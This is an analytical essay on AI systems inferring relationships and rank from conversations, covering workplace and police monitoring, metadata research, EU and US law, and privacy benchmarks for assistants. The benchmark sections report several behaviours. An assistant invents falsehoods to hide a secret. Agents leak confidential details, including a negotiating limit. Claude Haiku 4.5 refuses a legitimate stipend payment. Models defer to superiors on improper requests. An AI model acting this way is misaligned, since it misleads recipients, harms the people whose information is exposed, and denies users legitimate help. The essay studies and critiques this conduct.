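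Most of the input to PowerRank, an academic system that scored each speaker's power in a meeting, is a transcript with speakers' names. An employer could run a similar system on every call, though the evidence that PowerRank identifies the most powerful person comes from only ten meetings.

Some companies monitor conversations between staff and customers. Burger King announced in 2026 that it would put an AI chatbot named Patty in employees' headsets to track whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Politeness is one cue to a relationship, but when cashiers say "please" because they are being monitored, it is evidence only of a workplace rule.

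### Police and immigration officials

Police apply AI more directly to conversations between people. In February 2025, 404 Media reported that Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from seized phones, had added generative AI that summarises chat threads. In the company's announcement, a Pennsylvania detective credited the software with helping to connect a series of parcel thefts to an international crime ring, but a customer's praise doesn't show how accurate the summaries are. If a summary calls somebody the suspect's "boss" or "associate", the software has inferred a relationship, and an investigator who reads only the summary can't see the evidence for it. The phone will also contain messages from relatives and friends who aren't suspected of anything.

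Immigration officials care about relationships because a spouse or child often has a right to enter that a stranger doesn't, and they mostly learn about them by asking. In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection proposed that visitors from visa-waiver countries list their social media accounts from the past five years, along with the names, phone numbers and birth dates of their parents, spouses, siblings and children. Visitors would report these relationships themselves, though officials could compare their answers with what the accounts show.

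In 2019, the UK Home Office began using software to select which couples planning to marry it would investigate for a sham marriage. Public Law Project, a legal charity that obtained documents about the tool, says it uses the age difference between partners and flagged couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner unusually often. The tool scores facts about a couple, not their conversations. But couples in several countries submit chat logs as proof that a marriage is real, so officials could easily add a language model that rates how close two people sound. Couples who expected this could write their messages to convince the officials.

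### Recorders and chatbots that remember

Amazon agreed in July 2025 to buy Bee, whose wristband listens to the wearer's conversations all day and turns them into summaries and reminders. Victoria Song, who reviewed the device for The Verge, found that it had trouble telling real conversations from television and other media. An error like that could lead the device to record a television character's sister as the wearer's own.

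Bee said it doesn't keep the audio. That should remove some evidence about relationships, since both people and models did better with sound than with transcripts in FriendBench. Deletion helps less if the device infers relationships before the recording is deleted. A device worn at home for a year also collects far more text about the same few relationships than a 20-second clip does, mostly from people who didn't choose to use it.

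Chatbots with long memories raise the same problem in writing. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations unless the user turns this off. OpenAI presents the feature as a way to give more relevant answers. The Reflective Layer drew conclusions about relationships from such histories, but it does not show which guesses OpenAI's own system makes or stores.

### Finding a partner on Facebook without reading messages

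Older methods look only at who is connected to whom and ignore what people write. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (2013), Backstrom and Kleinberg took about 1.3 million Facebook users who listed a spouse or partner, hid the partner's identity, and tried to find the partner among each user's friends.

An obvious method is to pick whoever has the most mutual friends with the user. It works poorly, because people often share dozens of friends with a colleague or classmate who isn't especially close to them. A partner tends to know a few people from each part of someone's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore counted pairs of mutual friends who have no connection except through the couple:

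dispersion = number of pairs of mutual friends who aren't friends with each other and have no other friend in common within the user's network

They then divided this by the number of mutual friends. Suppose Colin shares 20 Facebook friends with Dev, a colleague, and all 20 work at the same company and know each other, so the dispersion is 0. He shares only six with his wife, Nell: two colleagues, two of his cousins and two old school friends. Of the 15 possible pairs among these six people, three know each other and the other 12 are connected only through Colin and Nell. The dispersion is therefore 12, and dividing by six gives 2. Nell scores higher than Dev, even though she shares fewer friends with Colin.

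The table shows how often each method ranked the real partner first. The dispersion figure is for a refined version that gives more weight to mutual friends who score highly.

| What the program used | Partner ranked first |
|---|---|
| Number of mutual friends | 24.7% |
| How often the user viewed each friend's profile | 30.1% |
| Number of photos together | 41.5% |
| Dispersion | 50.6% |
| All network and activity measures combined | 70.5% |

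Everyone in the study had at least 50 friends, so picking a friend at random would have identified their partner at most 2% of the time. Dispersion identified the partner for 60.7% of married users but only 34.4% of those "in a relationship", because a couple's social circles take time to join up. In unmarried relationships less than a year old, profile views worked better than dispersion.

These results depend on knowing that the user has a partner. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to tell single users from the rest, the network measures were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always guessing the more common status. Predictions based on age, gender, country and time on the site were right 67.9% of the time. The network measures may have done poorly because single people also have siblings and old friends who know several parts of their lives. The Enron program was similarly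 limited. It could pick the superior in an unequal pair but had not been trained to detect whether a pair was unequal.

The users had also announced their relationships. Two people hiding an affair may avoid meeting each other's cousins or adding them on Facebook, so dispersion would probably detect them less often.

### Phone records

Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford University studied telephone metadata, meaning the numbers, times and lengths of calls and texts but not their content. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that collected records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (Stanford News, 2016).

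*MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) reported preliminary results in which, among participants with a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60% and the most texted for over 70%. The final study identified partners with 80% accuracy from call volume and 76% from the number of daily texts, according to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*. Working out whether someone had a partner at all was harder. In the early data, a program could recognise more than eight in ten people with partners only if it also mislabelled one in three single people as having one.

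A few calls can reveal a medical condition as well as a relationship. One participant had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, so the team inferred a heart rhythm disorder. Phone numbers also offer little anonymity. PBS says the team found names for 82% of the numbers it tried to identify, using 70 minutes of web searches and a public records service that cost $19.95.

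At the time, the US National Security Agency could examine the records of anyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning people who had been in contact with the suspect and anyone in contact with those people. The Stanford team estimated that this could cover about 25,000 people for a single suspect. Many of them would have no real tie to the suspect, because two customers who call the same pizza parlour are two hops apart. The agency shut the programme down in 2019 and the law behind it lapsed the following year, but phone companies still keep such records. The researchers acknowledged that their volunteers were a small, unrepresentative group (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016), and they checked relationships only against Facebook profiles.

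Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that a social network can also deduce many of the ties between people who never joined, using its members' friendships with each other and the email contacts they share with it.

### What reading the words adds

Metadata is good for identifying the person who matters most to someone, but much less useful for working out why. When dispersion ranked somebody other than the spouse first, that person was often a relative. A message that begins "Hi Mum" would show how the two are related. Words can also show who asks and who approves. In the Enron tests, adding words and grammar to records of who wrote to whom raised accuracy by about ten points. A single message can be enough to infer a relationship, whereas call patterns take weeks to build up.

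People can disguise their words more easily than their habits. Two colleagues who keep an affair out of their messages may still call each other every night at eleven. Encryption hides what they say, but the phone company can still see that they called. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* therefore questions the idea that governments can make mass surveillance much less invasive by limiting it to metadata.

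### False alarms among 10,000 pairs

Suppose a company uses a detector to find undeclared relationships among its staff. Suppose also that 100 of 10,000 pairs of colleagues have one, and that the detector correctly classifies 90% of those pairs and 90% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden relationship | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden relationship | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
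| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or one in 12, are correct. If the detector wrongly flagged just 1% of the innocent pairs, 99 of its 189 flags would still be wrong.

A second check could help. If it were also 90% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, 81 real pairs and 99 others would still be flagged, so 45% of the flags would be correct. But a second model that reads the same messages is likely to misread the same friendly pairs. Better evidence would have to come from another source, such as expense records or a conversation with the people involved.

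The detector's flags are much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If complaints had narrowed the search to 100 pairs, of which 50 had a hidden relationship, it would flag 45 of those 50 and five of the other pairs. The same software could therefore be reasonable to use in an investigation but harmful when an employer runs it on everybody.

A false alarm about two colleagues may take up an hour of a personnel officer's time. But the colleagues may have to explain why they message each other at midnight, which could mean disclosing an illness or a divorce, and rumours about them may persist after the error is corrected. A correct flag can also do harm, for instance if it exposes a gay couple to a hostile manager.

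Wilneida Negrón of the nonprofit Coworker told the Associated Press that the workers with the least power in the labour market tend to be "testing grounds" for the more intrusive monitoring tools (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows*, 2026). The article also cites an investigation by three universities, which found that some common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

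### The case for monitoring

Employers have legitimate reasons to look at messages. Microsoft argues that a single message can do serious damage, and says its software can help find problems such as harassment, insider threats and breaches of regulations. Someone whose manager is harassing them may be too afraid to complain, so a system that works without a complaint could protect the people with the least power. US brokerage firms are required by their regulator to review business correspondence.

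For most of these purposes, the software has to recognise a threat or a leaked document, not a relationship. Rank can matter, since an invitation to dinner puts more pressure on a subordinate than on a peer, but the employer can look up each person's rank. The stronger argument for inferring relationships is that it could reveal secret ones, such as a buyer's marriage to a supplier or a manager dating someone they assess. Many companies ask staff to declare these relationships, but people with the most serious conflicts of interest have the most reason to hide them. This argument supports checking a suspicious contract or promotion, but it is much weaker as a reason to scan every pair of employees, because so many of the flags would be false.

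### A partner's name in EU law

An important European ruling on inferred relationships came from a Lithuanian case that did not involve AI. The country's law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The director of an environmental organisation failed to file a declaration, and argued that publication would violate his privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

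In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in case C-184/20 that preventing corruption was a legitimate aim and that the commission might need to know about a partner's business interests. But publishing the partner's name seemed to go beyond what was strictly necessary, since the website could say "spouse" or "partner" and list the interests. The commission said it didn't have enough staff to check every declaration itself, but the Court held that this could not justify the intrusion.

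The second part of the ruling concerns inference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader who knows the names of a man and his partner can usually deduce his sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that data counts as sensitive even if it reveals such information only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", because otherwise the extra protection for these categories would lose much of its effect.

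Taken literally, this covers a lot of data. A company that records employees' spouses for health insurance has data from which someone could deduce sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* says the practical implications could be significant. The Lithuanian case was about publishing names on the open internet, so a court might treat a closed payroll file less strictly. A system designed to identify romantic partners would be harder to defend. Dispersion ranked the partner first for 45.0% of the men on Facebook who were in a relationship with another man, without using anything they had written.

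In a 2023 case about Meta's data collection (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

### Friendships, rank and third parties

Friendship, rank and dependence are not special categories of data under the GDPR, so a guess that Moira and Colin are close gets only ordinary protection, which is still considerable. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about exam papers (C-434/16), the EU Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, and that the same information can relate to more than one person.

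The conclusion that Colin depends on his manager's friendship is therefore personal data about both of them. A company that stores it needs a legal basis and must in principle tell Colin, even though it got the information from Moira's messages. He can ask for a copy, have errors corrected, and in many cases object. The company may withhold parts whose disclosure would infringe Moira's rights, so each person may see only part of a conclusion about them both. The regulation's exception for purely personal activity probably covers Moira when she asks a chatbot about a message from Colin, but it doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot.

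The Lithuanian ruling gives third parties some further support, because the Court noted that the declarations also exposed people who held no public office, for whom preventing corruption was a weaker justification. An employer searching staff messages for conflicts of interest would face a similar objection from the relatives and friends who write to employees.

### The AI Act and text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission said the ban covers inferring emotion from the way someone types, but not analysing the sentiment of written text.

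A meeting assistant that rated employees' moods from their voices would therefore be illegal in most workplaces, but one that used the transcript would not break this rule. The ban covers emotions and intentions but not relationships, so software that analysed two employees' speech and inferred that they had met before would seem to fall outside it, although the GDPR would still apply.

Inferring relationships at work could instead count as a "high-risk" use under the Act. This class covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or helps decide on promotion and dismissal, as well as many uses by police and immigration authorities. High-risk systems need risk management, records and human oversight, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such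 as these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

### Employers' access to messages in the United States

No federal law in the United States gives employees a general right to keep their messages from an employer. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting other people's communications and breaking into stored ones, but its exceptions favour employers. One applies when somebody in the conversation consents, and employees often consent by accepting a company policy. Another lets the provider of a communications service look at messages stored on it, and an employer that runs its own email system generally counts as a provider. An employer can't normally use these exceptions to log in to an employee's private email account.

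New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law prohibits most private employers from spying on union organising, and a map of who talks to whom could identify the organisers. California's privacy law goes further by treating the inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone as personal information. Since 2023, employees of larger businesses have been able to request the inferences made about them.

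Where legislation is unclear, courts decide whether monitoring was reasonable. According to *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026), they weigh the employee's privacy against the employer's reasons, and consider notice, scope and proportionality. The leading case is *City of Ontario v. Quon*. In 2002, a Californian police department read texts that officers had sent on work pagers, to find out whether its monthly character limit was too low. Most of Sergeant Jeff Quon's messages were personal, and some were sexual. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the search did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people, including public employees, from unreasonable government searches. The department had a legitimate work-related purpose, and its policy had warned officers that it might read their messages.

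Quon's co-plaintiffs included his wife at the time, from whom he was separated, and a police employee with whom he was romantically involved. They sued because the department had also read their messages to him. They argued only that the search was unreasonable towards them because it was unreasonable towards Quon, so they lost when he did.

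## When an assistant needs to know the relationship

An assistant that never guessed at relationships would avoid many of the problems that monitoring creates, but it would write some bad messages. Even if the right response often depends on the relationship and users often don't state it, the assistant doesn't necessarily have to guess. It could ask the user, rely on a label that somebody has supplied, or write something acceptable to any recipient.

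### Messages that suit one relationship and not another

An assistant can't judge some messages from their words alone, because it also needs to know the relationship between the people involved. "You look exhausted, have you seen a doctor?" is kind from a sister but intrusive from a stranger on a train, and it could sound like a warning from a manager who is about to decide on a promotion. Many other requests, such as correcting a spreadsheet formula or summarising a lease, don't depend on any relationship.

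An assistant most clearly needs to know the relationship when it translates into Korean or Japanese. Suppose Moira asks an assistant to translate "I need the Hartley slides before nine" into Korean for Colin. The verb could be *pillyohae*, which suits a close friend or someone younger, *pillyohaeyo*, which is polite, or *pillyohamnida*, which is formal. The English sentence doesn't show which one to use, and any of them will suggest to Colin how Moira sees him. Korean newspapers use a plain style that addresses nobody in particular, but it would be odd in a message to one person. The polite form is a safe guess with most adults, though a close friend who suddenly received it might wonder what was wrong.

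Korean speakers also vary how much sympathy they put into words. In a 2025 study, Korean researchers compared 40 native speakers with a dozen language models. For each of twelve situations, such as a father's retirement or a close friend's disappointment in love, people and models chose among replies whose average lengths ranged from 9 to 43 words. People mostly preferred longer replies between parents and children and shorter ones between friends. Most of the models chose the longest reply more often than people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices came closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.52, while GPT-4o's correlation was 0.12. Neither a larger model nor extra training in Korean reliably improved the match.

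An AI wrote the longest reply in every case, so the models may have favored its style rather than its length. The models are also about two years old. But the prompts described each relationship, so the models had trouble using that information, not inferring it.

### Keeping a secret from a landlord, a colleague or a partner

The relationship can also affect how best to keep something private. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, built 792 scenarios in which an assistant drafts a reply for a user with something to hide, such as the job interview behind a request for time off. The person asking is from an institution, a peer, or someone intimate. Seven models tried three methods: leaving the private detail out, describing it more vaguely, and replacing it with a plausible falsehood. A simulated recipient then asked two follow-up questions, and another model read the conversation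 and tried to guess the secret. Each method got a score:

score = (1 − leakage) × usefulness

Leakage is 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for a guess in the right category. Usefulness measures whether the reply achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient.

| Who is asking, and what is at stake | No protection | Left out | Made vaguer | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institution; discrimination | 0.490 | 0.566 | 0.452 | 0.617 |
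| A peer; social cost | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| An intimate; discrimination | 0.823 | 0.749 | 0.824 | 0.860 |
| All scenarios | 0.694 | 0.730 | 0.664 | 0.764 |

Being vague with people close to the user barely helped in cases where the user risked discrimination. A partner who knows about someone's regular hospital appointments can work out what "a health matter" means. Leaving out an embarrassing detail worked better with peers than inventing a story.

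But the evidence that the best method varies with the relationship is fairly weak. The published totals imply that the three specific rows rest on about 27, 15 and 14 scenarios. Across the study, the choice of method explained 1% of the variation in scores, while differences between scenarios explained 98.4%. Often the secret was either obvious from the request or well hidden, whatever the assistant wrote.

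Replacement, the winning method, also involves lying. In one example, someone asks their partner about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the assistant replies, "You mixed up the names," then invents a milder incident involving another man. Xiao and colleagues defend replacement as a way for users to control information about themselves, and they rule it out where the recipient needs the truth. That defence doesn't cover this example, because the information is about a colleague. The score also doesn't account for what happens if the partner later finds out. Being caught in a lie would probably do more damage with a partner than with a landlord, so the score may especially overrate lying to a partner.

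### What workplace agents tell superiors, staff and outsiders

Rank and role affect what an assistant should pass on at work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 invented cases, 25 for each of five directions in which information can travel. In each case, an AI agent gets a task, such as sending someone a project update, and searches the user's email, chats and notes. It normally finds four items that the recipient needs and four that would be inappropriate to share. Its message counts as a violation if it discloses at least one of the inappropriate items.

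The table shows violation rates for three of the nine models and a simple average of all nine. The last row shows how much of the necessary information the messages contained.

| Direction | Average of nine models | GPT-5 | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to a superior | 39.6% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| Down, to staff | 21.2% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 11.8% |
| Sideways, to a peer | 36.0% | 41.7% | 66.7% | 12.5% |
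| Diagonally, to another part of the organisation | 29.6% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
| Outside the organisation | 23.0% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 14.8% |
| Necessary information included | 86.3% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks the most discreet, but it left out almost half of the information the recipients needed. Across models and directions, messages with more of the necessary information also tended to include more information that was inappropriate to share.

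All nine models committed more violations when writing to a superior than when writing to staff. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a rudimentary understanding of hierarchy. But the tasks also differed, and a report to a manager may call for more detail than an instruction to staff, which gives the agent more chances to include something it shouldn't. Each direction had 25 cases, so a single case changes a model's rate by about 4 percentage points.

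In one case, an agent wrote to a landlord to negotiate a lease for a company, and told him the highest rent the company would pay and the rent at which it would walk away. The agent surely recognised him as the landlord, since its message proposed lease terms to him. But it failed to apply an obvious consequence of the relationship, that negotiators don't tell the other side their limit. The figures were in the same document as the terms it had to propose, as they might well be in a real office.

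GPT-5.2 generated the cases and judged the messages. Three employees of a real company checked a sample and agreed with the labels for what was appropriate between 82.5% and 95% of the time. They also found some disclosures GPT-5.2 had missed, so the true violation rates are probably a little higher.

### Using a relationship and inferring one

A test can support the argument for inference only if the model has to work out the relationship. CI-Work requires this in some cases. Fu and colleagues modelled their instructions on an example that states the relationship ("my manager Susan"), but one of the resulting instructions asks for a message to "@ethan" about the quality of his code, and an agent would have to learn from the user's files that Ethan is junior to the user. The published scores don't separate cases where the relationship is stated from cases where it must be inferred, so a violation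 might mean that the agent misread the relationship or that it knew the relationship and ignored it.

Another experiment suggests that ignoring the relationship is a large part of the problem. When GPT-5 was instructed to consider the roles of sender and recipient before deciding what to share, its violation rate fell only from 27.8% to 22.1%. It also included less of the necessary information, 84.9% compared with 93.0% before.

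*IDP-Bench* tests whether models recognize when sharing something would expose people besides the user. Eight models from 2024 answered questions about each of 97 short stories. In one story, a social worker considers posting photos of herself with "her clients" on Facebook. The story states the relationship, so the model only has to recognize why it matters.

Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged partly to other people. They were worse at naming everyone else affected, with scores from 54% to 80%. Scores for judging whether sharing would be appropriate ranged from 60% to 96%.

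The right answer to that last question, about appropriateness, was always "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The smallest model may have done this in a smaller check with 17 new stories. It scored 100% on appropriateness and 0% on whether the information was co-owned, where the right answer was always "yes". Answering "no" to both questions in every story would have produced those scores. In the main test, the models judged appropriateness about as well overall (77%) as they did in stories where they had consistently identified the other people affected. High scores on appropriateness are therefore little evidence that the models had understood who was involved.

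Ebead and colleagues avoided this flaw by including cases in which sharing was right. They had language models play two characters, one of whom wanted private information from the other. In one set of examples, an online shop's delivery team may ask for a buyer's address after a purchase, but its marketing team may not. A courier company's employee who is just chatting with the buyer about laptops may not ask for it either, because the person asking must be acting in their job role at the time, as well as holding the job.

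With all four models in the main comparison, characters always gave the information to the rightful recipient, but in some conversations where a real process required the information, they also gave it to the wrong person. One employee told a colleague that she was married because the colleague asked what she had told the benefits desk. The characters' memories included each other's roles, so this too was a failure to use a relationship they already knew.

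These studies give the argument only limited support. They show that relationships matter, but also that models often handle them badly even when the relationship is known, which better inference wouldn't fix. To measure how many more violations occur when the agent has to infer the recipient's role, researchers could run each case with and without the role in the instruction and compare the results.

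### How often users leave it out

The premise that users often don't state the relationship is plausible, since someone who wants help with an email will probably paste it in and ask for a reply without explaining who the sender is. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which users overshared with AI systems and disagreed about what was private, and conclude that an assistant can't rely on users to specify what to withhold. That research is about private details rather than relationships, but a user who forgets to say that a diagnosis is secret may also forget to say that the recipient is a manager.

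Researchers and models wrote the instructions in the workplace tests, so the tests can't show what real users leave out. A sample of real requests would give a better estimate. Researchers would count the requests whose right answer depends on a relationship, then count how many of those don't state it. They would also need to check whether the assistant could find the relationship elsewhere. For example, a thread that begins "Hi Mum" leaves little to infer, and a company's assistant can look up Susan in the staff directory.

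### A boyfriend who wants to know where she is

The argument is strongest when the user can't be expected to state the important fact. An invented user writes, "My boyfriend worries when I'm out, so I share my location and send him a photo when I get there. On Thursday I forgot the photo and he didn't speak to me until Saturday. Can you help me write an apology that'll calm him down?"

She has stated the relationship type, but not whether she is free to stop sending the photos or what would happen if she did. If he punishes her for small lapses and she arranges her evenings to avoid it, he is controlling her, whether or not she would call it that. People in such relationships may describe the control as worry because their partner does, or because they have got used to it. The assistant would have to infer a power difference, and possibly fear, from an account in which she names neither.

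Two findings suggest that models would find this difficult. When language models read French and Egyptian film scenes, they tended to label coercion as legitimate authority. Models that read teenagers' private messages often took supportive words as a sign that the teenager felt supported. An assistant with the same tendencies might accept the boyfriend's concern as described and write a graceful apology, perhaps with a promise to be more careful next time, which would help him enforce the rule.

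A false accusation can also do harm. Perhaps he was in a serious car accident last year and she suggested the photos herself. The two days of silence may have followed an argument about something else. The assistant has heard only her side, in three sentences. If it tells her that her boyfriend is abusive, she may stop asking for help, or start to doubt a relationship that is strained but not dangerous. A controlling partner could also describe himself as the victim and quote the assistant's verdict in the next argument.

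An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks compare. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with an apology to a partner, and 100 of them are in controlling relationships. A model correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Of its 170 flags, 80 (47%) are right. Of the 830 users it doesn't flag, 20 (2.4%) are in controlling relationships.

Whether 47% is high enough depends on what the assistant does next. Acting on the guess is worthwhile when

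p > C ÷ (B + C)

where p is the chance that the guess is right, B is the good that acting does if it is right, and C is the harm that acting does if it is wrong. If accusing the boyfriend does as much harm when he is innocent as it does good when he is guilty, p has to be above 50%, so the assistant shouldn't accuse him. But it could ask, "What would happen if you didn't send the photo?" Suppose that question does 20 times as much good in a controlling relationship as it does harm in any other. Then p has to be above only 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The question is worth asking of everyone the model flagged, but not of the rest.

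The assistant can therefore respond without deciding whether the relationship is abusive. It could help with the message but leave out any promise about future photos, say that two days of silence is a harsh response to a forgotten photo, and ask whether she feels able to say no to him. It could also mention that confidential helplines talk to people who aren't sure what to call their situation. This is still risky if he reads her phone, so the assistant might first ask whether anyone else can see the conversation.

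A good test of this skill would need pairs of stories in which the user describes the same behaviour, but other details make one relationship controlling and the other not. A model that treated every worried partner as an abuser would do badly, and so would one that never noticed control. People who work with victims of abuse could write the stories and judge the replies. The test should also score the model's reply to the user, since a model might recognise control when asked about it directly and still write an apology for the user without comment.

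### Asking the user

For many tasks, asking about the relationship is better than guessing. If Moira wants a message to Colin in Korean, the assistant can ask whether the two of them speak casually to each other. She can answer in seconds without revealing anything more about the friendship.

Asking works less well when an assistant handles dozens of messages a day, because people who get constant questions stop reading them carefully. It fails when nobody is there to answer, such as when an agent replies to email overnight. The user may also not know the answer. The woman with the photos might sincerely reply that her boyfriend isn't controlling, so asking what happens when she says no is more useful than asking whether he is controlling. And users can give only their own view of the relationship, which the other person may not share.

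### Relying on a label

Someone could also supply the relationship in advance, by marking a contact as "manager" or connecting the assistant to an organisation chart. If the label is correct, the assistant doesn't have to guess. But labels go out of date when people are promoted or separate, and one label may not be enough. If Moira is listed only as "manager", the assistant might write to her too formally on Colin's behalf. Labels can also lead a model to give less weight to the conversation itself. In English film scenes, models named plausible relationships less often when they were given correct information about closeness and rank.

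Telling an assistant something also doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) placed AI agents that knew private facts about their users on a simulated social network. Even with explicit privacy instructions, leakage rates stayed above 37.8%. Those instructions were about privacy rather than relationships, but an assistant that ignores them may also ignore being told that someone is the user's manager.

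### Copying the user's earlier messages

An assistant can sometimes match the tone of a relationship without deciding what the relationship is. If Colin has written to Moira in polite Korean for three years, the assistant can use the same verb endings when it drafts his next message. It has to copy Colin's messages, not hers, because a Korean manager may write casually to an employee who is expected to answer politely.

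This approach can't help with a first message to someone new. It also repeats the tone of earlier messages, even if they were stiffly polite because they were written the week after an argument. And it covers only tone, while Colin's earlier messages may show how he addresses Moira but not whether she should see his medical records.

### Playing safe

A cautious default would be to write politely and withhold information when in doubt. This suits messages to strangers and information that would be hard to take back. However, it can also lead the assistant to refuse appropriate requests. This problem is easy to miss if a test contains only inappropriate requests, because every refusal then counts as correct.

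In their simulation, Ebead and colleagues gave some characters memories of being sceptical people who check before sharing. These characters were more reluctant to give information to the wrong person, but they sometimes refused people who were entitled to it. In a separate trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play its character at all, even when a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. It described the set-up as a social engineering attack, a response that would leave a real student unpaid.

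Caution also had drawbacks in the workplace tests. With a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, GPT-5's violation rate fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of necessary information in its messages fell by 12. In Xiao and colleagues' scenarios, vague replies sounded evasive, which would probably lead a conversation partner to ask more questions. After two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions, the rate of exact correct guesses at the secret rose by nearly 12 points.

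### Inferring without storing

The last option is to let the assistant guess the relationship but not save the guess. It could infer from a thread that Colin and Moira are friends, use that to choose a tone, and then discard it. This answers the strongest privacy objections, since no profile exists for an advertiser or an employer to obtain. Keeping no record matters even more for the woman with the photos, because if her boyfriend uses the same account, a saved note that she may be in a controlling relationship could put her in danger.

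However, an assistant that forgets its guess about a relationship has to guess again each time, so it may treat Colin as a friend on Monday and as a stranger on Tuesday. It also can't combine evidence from many conversations, which would probably improve its guesses. The user can't correct a guess she never sees, and the reply can still reveal that guess to the recipient. An assistant could reduce these problems by storing only what the user has confirmed, such as "casual Korean with Colin", which records how to write to him but not why.

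### The cost of deference

Knowing who has power over whom could also make an assistant worse at resisting improper requests. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six language models high- or low-status roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk to each other. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked.

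The models reproduced some of the effects of power on people. In four of the six models, high-status speakers said "I" less and "we" more, as leaders do in human groups. Low-status speakers adapted their wording to the other person slightly more than high-status speakers did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All six models were more easily persuaded by a superior than by a subordinate, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. When a request came from a superior, they were also somewhat more likely to go along with it even if they should have refused.

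These gaps were small and tended to be smaller in larger models. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and people agreed with it only about 80% of the time. The prompts assigned the roles, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model infers status from a conversation. Both speakers were also models playing characters, rather than an assistant and its user.

An instruction could reduce the effect in some models. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, superiors persuaded it 1.8% of the time and subordinates 1.6%, down from 18.2% and 15.7%. But hardly anyone could then persuade it, including people who may have had good arguments. A useful correction would stop the model from considering rank but still let good arguments persuade it.

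An assistant may also defer to its own user. In CI-Work, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed the material to include without first checking whether it was sensitive. One instruction told the agent to mention to Ethan that management had discussed putting him on a formal improvement plan. Fu and colleagues count compliance as a failure. Other people in the company had an interest in keeping that discussion confidential, even if a manager might claim the right to tell Ethan.

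Assistants can't ignore rank, because a person's authority sometimes determines what information they may have. For example, a payroll officer may need Colin's bank details, but his friends don't. However, an assistant that infers authority from the way somebody writes gives a fraudster a reason to write like Moira. If the assistant wrongly guesses that Moira is a close friend, Colin might send her an awkwardly familiar message, which he can apologise for. But if it mistakes a stranger for Moira, it could send his bank details to a thief. Before sharing information like that, it should check the sender's identity and role in the company's own systems, however convincing the message sounds.
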